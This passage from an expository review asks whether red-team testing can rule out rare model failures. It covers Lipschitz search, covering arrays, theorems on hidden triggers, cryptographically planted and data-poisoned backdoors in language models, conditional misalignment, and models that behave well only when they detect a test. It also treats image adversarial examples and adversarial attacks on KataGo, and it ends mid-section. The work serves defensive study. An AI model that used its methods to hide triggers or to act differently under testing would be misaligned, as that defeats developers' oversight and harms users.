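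But a Lipschitz bound does not guarantee that the climb will succeed. It limits how steeply the score can change, but the score may still rise to a low peak and fall again before the climb reaches the failure. The scoring method must also register mild misbehaviour. If it gives every refusal a zero, the tester has no slope to follow. And if the score is the probability that a prompt draws a harmful answer, measuring the slope takes many answers. A tester needs about 700 answers to each prompt to have an 80% chance of telling a probability of 10% from one of 15%.

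If failures fill regions, it is also easier to find how far a known failure extends. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that starts from one failing input and moves in a fixed direction for as long as the program keeps failing. When it reaches a safe input, it turns back with half the step size, and it keeps doing this until it finds the edge of the region. Repeating the search in several directions outlines the region. The method assumes a single convex region, so a developer who used it to check a repair could still miss a second region elsewhere.

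### The reply that only a few directions matter

Researchers often represent prompts with hundreds of numerical coordinates, which would make a covering grid impractical. Defenders of broad search can reply that most of these coordinates don't affect whether the model misbehaves. If behaviour varies along only two or three meaningful directions, such as the topic of a request and how openly it asks for something harmful, then the first rows of the table apply rather than the last.

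Bishop found defects like this in the reactor software. One of them caused a failure on only about 1 in 10,000 random inputs, but its failure region looked very large in many of the plots because the failure depended on just one or two of the input values. When those were held at values that caused the failure, the program failed whatever the others were.

A tester would need far fewer random draws if the badness score depended on only a few of its coordinates. Suppose it has ten coordinates but depends on only two. The failing region around an input that scores 0.7 then stretches across the full range of the other eight, so it fills at least 0.0064 of the space, unless the input is near the edge. With 467 random draws, the tester has a 95% chance of hitting that region without knowing which two coordinates matter.

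A full guarantee needs nearly as few tests. If the 13 positions on each axis are numbered from 0 to 12, there are 169 pairs of numbers a and b, and each pair defines one test. The test's ten coordinates are a, b, a + b, a + 2b and so on up to a + 8b, with 13 subtracted until each is between 0 and 12. Across the 169 tests, any two of the ten coordinates take every combination of positions. If every test scores 0.3 or less, the covering argument rules out failures whichever pair of coordinates the score depends on. Software testers call this kind of design a covering array.

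The reply holds only if the remaining directions have little effect on the score everywhere, including on inputs that nobody has tried. If the other eight coordinates can together change the score by up to 0.1, they use up half of the margin of 0.2 between the tested scores and the threshold. A tester who knew the two main coordinates would then need 26 points on each of those axes instead of 13, for a total of 676 tests. If the other eight can change the score by 0.2, no number of tests spread over the two main coordinates is enough.

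The tester's measure of distance must also reflect what the system does with an input. Chen and colleagues say that distance should indicate how likely two inputs are to share the same failure behaviour. Their example is a program that recognises objects by shape, basic colour and whether they are larger than one cubic metre. A light-red sphere of 3.2 cubic metres and a deep-blue sphere of 2.7 cubic metres have a distance of 1, because they differ only in basic colour. Both are larger than one cubic metre, so the difference in volume does not affect the distance. The right measure can also place scattered failures in a single region. In the faulty program with multiples of 4, the failing inputs are isolated on an ordinary graph, but almost all of them fall in the same place if the coordinates are the remainders after division by 4.

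Finding such coordinates was possible there because the rule was known. Comparing the text of the inputs is a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues consider a program that checks dates, which should accept "2019-01-31" and "1998-12-24" but reject "2019-01-3X". By common measures of how much two strings differ, "2019-01-31" is closer to the invalid string than to the other valid date.

For a language model, somebody has to propose the directions, as Munshi and colleagues did when they rated prompts by indirectness and claimed authority. One way to test a proposal is to compare the model's behaviour on prompts with the same ratings. If two such prompts score 0.1 and 0.6, the ratings leave out something important, and no value of L can fit the scores, because the distance between the prompts is zero. If the scores agree, the proposal has some support, but only for the kinds of variation that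 somebody thought to include. Bishop's evidence comes from programs that people wrote line by line, and a trained network may depend on more things than those programs do. For example, if a secret password switched on harmful behaviour, that direction would seem unimportant in every comparison between prompts that did not contain the password.

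## The view that failures can be too scattered or hidden for any search

Broad testing will almost certainly miss a failure that depends on a secret password. Srivastava works out how much a tester can learn about a model that may contain such a failure. The model has an internal switch that is on only when the input contains a trigger. While the switch is off, the model's outputs are identical to a safe model's. The trigger appears in a test input with probability ε and in a deployment input with a larger probability δ.

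Suppose a tester draws m test inputs at random. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ none of them contains the trigger, and the results are then identical to those of a safe model. The tester has no way to tell whether the failure rate in deployment is zero or δ. If every triggered input fails and no other input does, Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the deployment failure rate will, for at least one of the two models, be wrong on average by at least

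(δ/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With ε at 1 in a million, δ at 10% and 100,000 tests, that is 2.3 percentage points, when the true rate is either zero or 10%. The rule of three still bounds the failure rate in testing at 3 in 100,000, but it gives no information about δ.

### Why clever queries may not help

Srivastava's second theorem covers adversarial search. The tester may submit any input, including inputs outside the test distribution, and may choose each one based on all previous replies.

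The theorem relies on a failure set with no pattern. A hash function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1 in a way that looks random, so two prompts that differ by a comma get unrelated numbers. An input fails if its number is below ε. The tester knows how the model's designer picked the hash function, but not which one came up. The proof then has four steps:

1. Whatever the first query is, its number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the query hits the failure set with probability ε.
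2. A clean reply shows only that this one input has a number of at least ε. The numbers of any m different inputs are independent, so the reply carries no information about any other input. The second query also hits with probability ε, and so does every later one, however the tester chooses it.
3. The probability of at least one hit in m queries is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is mε.
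4. If no query hits, every reply is one that the safe model would also have given, so the tester cannot tell the models apart.

Random polynomials provide the independence that step 2 requires, and a computer can actually run them. Knowing the height of a random straight line at one point gives no information about its height at another, although two points determine the whole line. Similarly, in the modular arithmetic that Srivastava uses, knowing m − 1 values of a random polynomial with m coefficients gives no information about its value at another point.

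If ε is 1 in a million, 100,000 queries have a 9.5% chance of finding a failure. An expert who studied every reply would do no better than a program submitting random strings.

Adversarial search therefore beats sampling only where the failure set has structure to exploit. A hash-based failure set has no gradual progression from mild to severe behaviour for a search to follow, and its members share no topic or style. Srivastava notes that practical defences against triggers also depend on structure. Some look for triggered inputs that cluster in the model's internal activity, and others check whether small changes to an input alter the answer.

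However, the randomness that hides these failures from testers also makes users unlikely to encounter them. Averaged over the possible hash functions, an input in deployment also fails with probability ε, whatever the deployment distribution. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction cannot make a trigger rare in testing and common in use. If the public sends 10 million prompts to the model in the example, about 10 will fail, and an adversary has the same 1 in a million chance per attempt. The estimation error that the theorem guarantees is about 2 in 10 million, which matters only if a handful of failures would be disastrous.

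### Triggers that only a key holder can produce

A trigger can be absent from tests but common in use only if someone knows something the tester does not. Srivastava's third result uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only when applying the function to the second part gives the first. If each part is 128 bits long, a random pair matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Anyone who holds the trapdoor can find a matching second part for any first part, so every deployment input can contain the trigger (δ = 1).

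The result holds only if the tester cannot run the calculation forwards. Otherwise the tester could pick any second part, compute the first from it and submit the pair. The condition is reasonable for a tester who sees only the model's answers, but a tester with access to the weights might be able to extract the function.

An earlier construction avoids this condition. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm adds a backdoor, which consists of a planted trigger and the behaviour it switches on. The trigger is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The classifier treats part of each application as a possible signature and approves the loan if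 the signature is valid. The firm can then sell approvals by telling applicants which details to change. Even if the bank finds the code that checks signatures, it cannot feasibly construct an input that activates the backdoor.

The failure rate is therefore negligible, yet every application has a failing version close by.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor whose existence is undetectable to someone with the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, and the firm only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. It is easier to copy, though, because the same secret change works on every input, so anyone who learns it from one case can reuse it. As a partial remedy, they propose averaging the classifier's output over many randomly altered copies of each input, which forces nearby inputs to get similar results. This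 protects against backdoors triggered by changes much smaller than the random ones, but whoever plants the backdoor can use larger changes if they know the size of the random ones.

A monitor that checks inputs during deployment has an easier task than a red team, because the attacker has to submit the trigger to it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that its output changes on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender then receives either the altered function with the trigger or the original function with an ordinary input, and must determine which pair it was given. The defender can win efficiently if the function belongs to a class that is efficiently learnable from examples. But if the attacker can use any circuit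 of reasonable size, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient defence works, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change.

### Whether training can produce such failures

One objection is that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a failure set like the hash-based one, because networks learn patterns that many examples share, and a random scatter of inputs has no pattern. Srivastava accepts that the theorems concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden switches. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuit, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

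Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves part of this objection. An attacker who cannot edit a model directly may still be able to poison its training data by adding examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. If training on those examples makes the model respond to new triggers as the attacker intended, the training procedure has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

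Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. Under a simple rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was in the upper half of its range. Under a hash-like rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was in the upper half of its range. After training with 10,000 triggers, the models applied the simple rule to new sequences with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93% accuracy. Under the hash-like rule, both the models and the defenders stayed within about two percentage points of 50%, which is chance.

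The models had nevertheless memorised much of the hash-like training data, and classified 82 to 87% of it correctly. Training can therefore create isolated failures one at a time, but only about as many as there are examples. Ten thousand sequences out of roughly 10⁴⁸ possible ones would never turn up by accident. But the models also gave the planted response to 8 to 30% of new sequences that were not triggers, so a tester who tried a few dozen sequences of this kind would probably have noticed it.

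Kaneko's proof is less useful to a red-teamer than to a defender who has already caught some triggers, because it assumes labelled examples of triggers, and a tester with a clean result has none. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, as the firm described by Goldwasser and colleagues does. Most importantly, a rule can be easy to learn but very hard to find. For example, a network could learn from ordinary training examples to respond to a password of four words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, but a tester would have 10¹⁶ possible passwords to search.

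### How isolated planted triggers are

Experiments show that many planted triggers are less isolated than a password, because other inputs can set off the same behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 language models with backdoors. In one set of tests, they tried the planted trigger and about 24,000 other tokens (words or pieces of words) on about 150 prompts each. In 14 of 28 cases, at least one other token set off the bad behaviour at least as often as the planted trigger.

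Three more sophisticated methods, which follow the model's gradients towards the bad behaviour, never found the trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals without using the backdoor. This would be expected if a trigger has little slope around it to follow. Trying every candidate worked because the list was short and included the trigger, but each sweep still needed about 3.6 million answers. A sweep of all two-token combinations would need about 86 billion.

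Triggers based on meaning were easier to set off. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to misbehave in response to various references to Joe Biden, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, in up to 97% of cases. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted ones can activate a backdoor.

Other triggers are narrower. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a three-word trigger that succeeded 99% of the time when the prompt contained all three words, but only 21% of the time when it contained just one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a specially punctuated form of the word "deployment". The detection method produced similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the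 backdoor. A red-teamer who saw only the model's answers could have tried all of these prompts and found no failure. A tester with access to the weights may do better. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models.

### Triggers that arise from data

Triggers can also emerge from combinations of training data that look harmless separately. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included similar lists that an ordinary model had written for other users, the second model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none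 of the others. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, from 6.7% to 15.7% under one system prompt, but not under a normal one.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns to connect the unusual behaviour with the name Michael by contrast with clean examples, which contain neither. If every training example contains the name, its presence doesn't help predict when the behaviour occurs. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore get a clean result, then create a trigger by mixing the same data with clean data.

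The researchers chose the name in these experiments, but a trigger can also form without anyone choosing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked it eight general questions, 100 times each, and got no misaligned answers. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. With no misaligned answers in 800, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misaligned answers. That bound is valid for those eight questions but far too low for questions about the sea.

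The same happened with computer code. After training on data in which 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to answer in a code template, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, respectively.

These failures occur when a prompt shares a feature with the harmful training data, so they fill regions that a broad search could reach rather than being scattered at random. But a tester who does not know about the fish recipes has little reason to ask about fishing. The connection can be even less obvious. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century.

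Searches do find such failures in commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search that needs only the model's answers, and found unintended behaviours in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. These included rejecting true facts when a question has a particular format. They attribute many of the behaviours to accidental patterns in the training data.

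### Accidental, planted and strategic failures

The worst case deserves more or less weight depending on how a failure got into the model. Accidental failures, such as the response to fishing trips, are unintended side effects of training. The hash-based failure set represents them poorly, because they follow patterns in the data that a search can exploit. Finding no failures in a narrow search may still be misleading, but a wider search or knowledge of the training data can help.

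Someone who plants a failure wants it to survive testing. If the planter can write to the weights or control the randomness of training, the cryptographic results apply directly, and no amount of testing through prompts is enough to rule the failure out. If the planter can only poison the training data, those results do not apply, but a trigger made of a long random password is nearly as hard to find for a tester who sees only the model's answers. The worst case is therefore a fair model of a careful planter, though it is too pessimistic when words related to the trigger also set off the failure. Whoever knows the trigger controls how often the failure occurs in use.

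Strategic failures would come from a model that behaves well when it detects a test and badly when it does not. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for this, but they note that the analogy is flawed because the trigger in their game is random, whereas a strategic model's trigger would have to arise from its architecture and training. They doubt defences that rely on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They see more promise in methods that detect how the model works out whether it is in training, and they note that a developer can also examine the full training record.

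A strategic model could make ε close to zero and δ close to one without a secret key, because its trigger would be whatever distinguishes real use from a test. More prompts of the same kind would then add almost nothing, as in Srivastava's first theorem. But unlike a random hash, the difference between tests and real use is something testers can try to remove by making their tests more realistic. The worst case describes this situation well only if the model's trigger is something testers cannot imitate, such as convincing news of events that happen after the test.

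## What adversarial examples in images and in Go showed

The image classifiers and Go programs of the 2010s and early 2020s did very well in ordinary tests, yet researchers who searched for failures found them easily, even though nobody had planted triggers in these systems. The main image results date from 2013 to 2019 and the main Go results from 2022 to 2024. These results remain the best evidence against treating a random sample with no failures as proof that failures are hard to find.

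### Pockets or broad directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change to each that would change the label. An optimisation program adjusted all the pixels together, trying to keep the change small while raising the network's score for the new label. For every image they tried on every network they studied, they found a change that people could barely see.

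Random changes did much less damage than optimised ones. One network was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. When the optimiser chose the changes, a typical change of 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, was enough to make the network mislabel every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, produced an error rate of 0%.

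Szegedy and colleagues concluded that smoothness does not hold for deep networks, at least for changes that people can barely see. They suggested that the failures were "pockets" of very low probability, spread as densely as the rational numbers among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so random tests would never reveal an error, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. This would be the most extreme form of the scattered dots in the earlier square. But the paper points out that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

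Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation that needs no pockets. Consider a classifier that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Let m be the average size of a weight. If an adversary changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by

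εmn.

If the changes have random signs instead, they mostly cancel out, and with weights of similar size the total typically moves by only about εm√n. The adversary's change therefore moves the total √n times as far as random noise of the same size, which is 28 times as far for an MNIST digit and 388 times as far for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

Many parts of a deep network behave almost linearly because this makes the network easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether an attack based on a linear approximation would work on deep networks. They calculated once, for each pixel, which direction would increase the network's error, and moved every pixel that way by the same amount. With a step of 0.25, one type of network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, compared with about 1% of ordinary ones. When they moved an image further in the chosen direction, the wrong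 label persisted over a wide, continuous range.

They also noted that different networks often mislabel the same altered image. Networks that learn similar weights from similar data would be fooled by changes in the same directions, whereas there would be little reason for failures to coincide if they were pockets left by accidents of training. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an image designed to fool the deep one, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

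Two papers question the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an image and its altered version usually lie on different pieces. The path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable, and describes a rival theory that the alterations contain patterns that help predict labels but that people do not notice. These objections cast doubt on linearity as the cause, but they do not support the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets, because the badness score can bend many times along a path and still rise steadily.

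### How many directions lead to a failure

If failures lie in broad directions, it should be possible to count those directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues did this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) by looking for changes at right angles to one another that all caused errors.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat and lies at a distance of 1 from an image. A change of size 1 must point straight at the boundary to reach it, but a change of size 5 can point well to one side and still reach it. Up to (5/1)² = 25 mutually perpendicular changes of size 5 can all reach the boundary. If the boundary were at a distance of 2, only 6 could, since (5/2)² = 6.25.

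For a simple network trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image, out of 784 dimensions. About 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. When the researchers drew random changes of size 5 from the space spanned by the directions, 99% fooled the first network and 89% fooled the second. A tester who knew the 44 directions could therefore find failures by random sampling, but one sampling from all 784 dimensions would rarely move far enough along any of those directions to cause a failure.

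The count depends on how large a change is allowed, and 5 is large for these images. A change of that size, spread evenly, alters each pixel by about 0.18. Moving an image about 4 towards the nearest image of a different digit was enough to cross the decision boundary of a linear classifier of the same digits. Convolutional networks, which are more typical of image recognition, had fewer failing directions, about 15, of which 2 transferred to another network.

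More recently, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let an attacker alter only a random subset of an image's pixel values. On a large network trained on photographs, attacks became much less successful only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the 150,528 values. If the failures had been isolated points, an attacker restricted to a random tenth of the values would almost always have missed them. If the failures instead lay beyond a flat boundary, the attacker could still reach them, but would have to move √10 (about 3.2) times as far in straight-line distance. The measured success rates closely followed this scaling.

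### Twenty million clean samples and a failure next to each one

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used an artificial task in which every input has a definite correct answer. This avoided the dispute that can always arise with photographs over whether an altered image is a fair test. They placed two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. A network received a random point from one of the spheres and had to decide which sphere it came from.

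A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, correctly classified all 20 million new test points, 10 million from each sphere. By the rule of three, its failure rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

They then ran an adversarial search. It started from a random point and took up to 1,000 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's error, and returned the point to its sphere after every step. Every input it tried therefore had a known correct answer and could have come up in the random sample. On the inner sphere, the search found failures at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

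The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains how failures can be so rare and so close. On the inner sphere, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. If we call any one direction "up", the heights of random points follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.045.

Suppose the network fails on every point above a height of 0.23, which together form a single cap on the sphere, and nowhere else. The edge of the cap is 5.2 standard deviations above the centre, so only about 1 random point in 10 million lands inside it. But most points have heights close to zero, so they are only about 0.23 from the cap.

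Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for a given failure rate, the average distance from a point to the nearest failure is greatest when the failures form a cap. They also showed that lowering the failure rate increases this distance only slightly. In 500 dimensions, a failure rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most about 0.10. Reducing the rate to 1 in 10 million, a 100,000-fold improvement, raises the limit only to about 0.23.

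They compared this limit with measurements from 60 networks, ranging from a single hidden layer to eight layers. Wherever the failure rate was high enough to measure, the failures were about as far from ordinary points as the limit allows, so they did not appear unusually scattered.

In high dimensions, a failure set can be connected and extremely rare, yet close to almost every input. In the first section's square, by contrast, a connected block of failures was far from most inputs, and scattered dots were close to most of them. The clean sample of 20 million gave the correct failure rate but almost no information about how far a typical input was from a failure. The adversarial search succeeded because the network's error rose along a path that the search could follow.

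The results depended on the number of dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 to 90 dimensions, the search stopped finding failures as training went on. With 100 dimensions, it still found them at a distance of about 0.7. The failed searches do not prove that the lower-dimensional spaces contained no failures, but the difference is consistent with the geometry.

### From errors in noise to the nearest failure

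Ford and colleagues found a similar relationship for real images with random noise. The analysis adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values of an image that the classifier labels correctly. It assumes that the boundary of the failure set is flat and lies at distance D from the image.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary affects whether the image crosses it. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The failure rate in noise, μ, is the probability that it exceeds D:

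μ = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

For a failure rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.1, the nearest failure is therefore 0.23 away.

The noise as a whole is much larger because it is spread over every pixel value, and its typical length is σ√n. For the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, n is 3,072, so the typical length is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A 1% failure rate under noise of this size implies a failure at 0.23, about 24 times closer. With only three pixel values, the typical length would be 0.17, and the nearest failure would be farther away than most of the noisy images.

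The same formula shows that passing a noise test establishes little. If 10,000 noisy copies of an image produce no failures and the boundary is flat, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the nearest failure is at least 0.34 away. Testing 2,000 times as many copies, or 20 million, without a failure would raise that distance to only 0.51, which is still less than a tenth of the size of the noise.

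The formula is exact only for a flat boundary, but Ford and colleagues found it a good approximation for most of the images and networks they tested. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The noise typically had a size of 31.4. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and an adversarial search found one at 0.189. They plotted a two-dimensional slice containing the photograph, an error from the noise and the error from the search, and both errors were in the same connected region. Some other slices were more complicated.

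If the failure set had a different shape, the original image could be much farther from a failure at the same noise failure rate. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier failed only on images more than 5.7 away from the original. About 1% of the noisy copies would still fail, but the original would be 5.7 from the nearest failure instead of 0.23. One bound holds for any shape, but it applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the original. With a 1% failure rate, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of a failure. In this example they are, because a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 inside the boundary. Original photographs don't mathematically have to be close to failures too, but for trained networks they were found to be.

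### Failures on and off the data

For real images, a low error rate does not require failures to be as close to ordinary images as they are now. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical failure set for MNIST that contained 1% of the digits but was an average of 6.59 away from the digits. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its failures were only 1.3 away on average. Better training could in principle move failures much farther from ordinary images without making them rarer.

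In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued that the classifier in the spheres experiment failed on the spheres themselves because it had too few training points for the number of dimensions. They were more concerned about inputs just outside the data. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so they occupy something like a thin sheet in a much larger space. A classifier can be right everywhere on the sheet and wrong immediately beside it. Its failure rate on real images would then be exactly zero, and no sample of them, however large, could reveal the problem.

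Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, support part of this argument with an experiment on artificial drawings. They trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program generated the drawings and their correct labels, so they could use 66 million training examples and know exactly which images the program could have produced. The network labelled 98.75% of new drawings correctly. When an attacker could make barely visible changes to the pixels, accuracy fell to 12.9%. When the attacker could only adjust the program's settings for drawing the curve, so that every image was one the program could have produced, the most effective attack left accuracy at 94.8%. Most of the remaining errors were on drawings that people also found ambiguous.

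This result limits what the spheres experiment shows about other tasks. With enough data, a network can apparently avoid most glaring errors on genuine inputs, even under attack. However, Kindermans and Staats found that this became harder as the number of dimensions grew.

A classifier can fail on very few real images and still fail on a huge share of all possible images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, and it identified a digit in 98% of them, with an average confidence of 93%. Testing a classifier on real digits and finding few or no errors gives no information about such images.

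### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, an adversary can only make legal moves, not edit pixels. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. The strongest programs learned mainly by playing against themselves, which gave them many chances to find and correct their own weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

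The first adversary trained against KataGo won 99.9% of its games by tricking it into passing too early, although this worked only when KataGo looked few or no moves ahead. After the researchers added a rule that prevented early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it exploited a different weakness to win all 1,048 games against the version that did not look ahead. KataGo's 1,000 wins had shown only that the first attack no longer worked.

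The second attack also worked when KataGo looked ahead. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues estimated made it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97% of games. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

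The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it was not a strong player in general. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players used the method to beat several more leading programs. The weakness was therefore a broad type of position that a person could recognise and create, rather than a particular sequence of moves.

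KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Its developer, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on a Go forum, recalled that the problem with ring-shaped groups became known around 2020 or 2021, and that the other programs tested at the time shared it. Years of ordinary games had given some warning of the problem, but had not shown that an opponent could win almost every game by exploiting it.

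### How the Go defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version. After more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was examining 4,096 positions per move instead of the 32 it had examined in the earlier 50 games.

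In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's convolutional network. New adversaries beat every defence, though some did so only when the program examined relatively few positions.

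| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring and gift positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an adversary trained separately | 81% | 512 |
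| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring that changed its size or the stones inside it. Human players found them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not generalise in the same way. In the nine-round defence, each new version soon learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games, but the next adversary usually found another variation.

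A program's defences can therefore cover only part of what looks to a person like a single region of failures. A red-teamer who finds that KataGo handles a few kinds of ring should not assume that it can handle the rest, because people's sense of which positions are similar was a poor guide to how the program would respond.

The defences did make attacks more difficult. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and thought that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

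The transformer's defeat suggests that the ring weakness does not come from convolutional networks alone. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer without having trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to handle a ring.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs could still be unusually vulnerable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a different attack on programs trained by self-play, using seven small games and five training methods. The adversary removed some of the program's available moves, which an opponent in Go cannot do. In one family of poker games, removing deliberately chosen moves was 2.2 times as damaging as removing moves at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as damaging when it had 5,531. Further training did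 not help the programs recover. All of these games are tiny compared with Go, but the trend suggests that random disruption becomes a worse guide to deliberate attacks as games grow.

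## Whether failures of language models form regions

Prompts are discrete, unlike pixel values, which can vary continuously. Whether a language model's failures form regions therefore depends on how one chooses to measure the distance between prompts.

### Three distances between prompts

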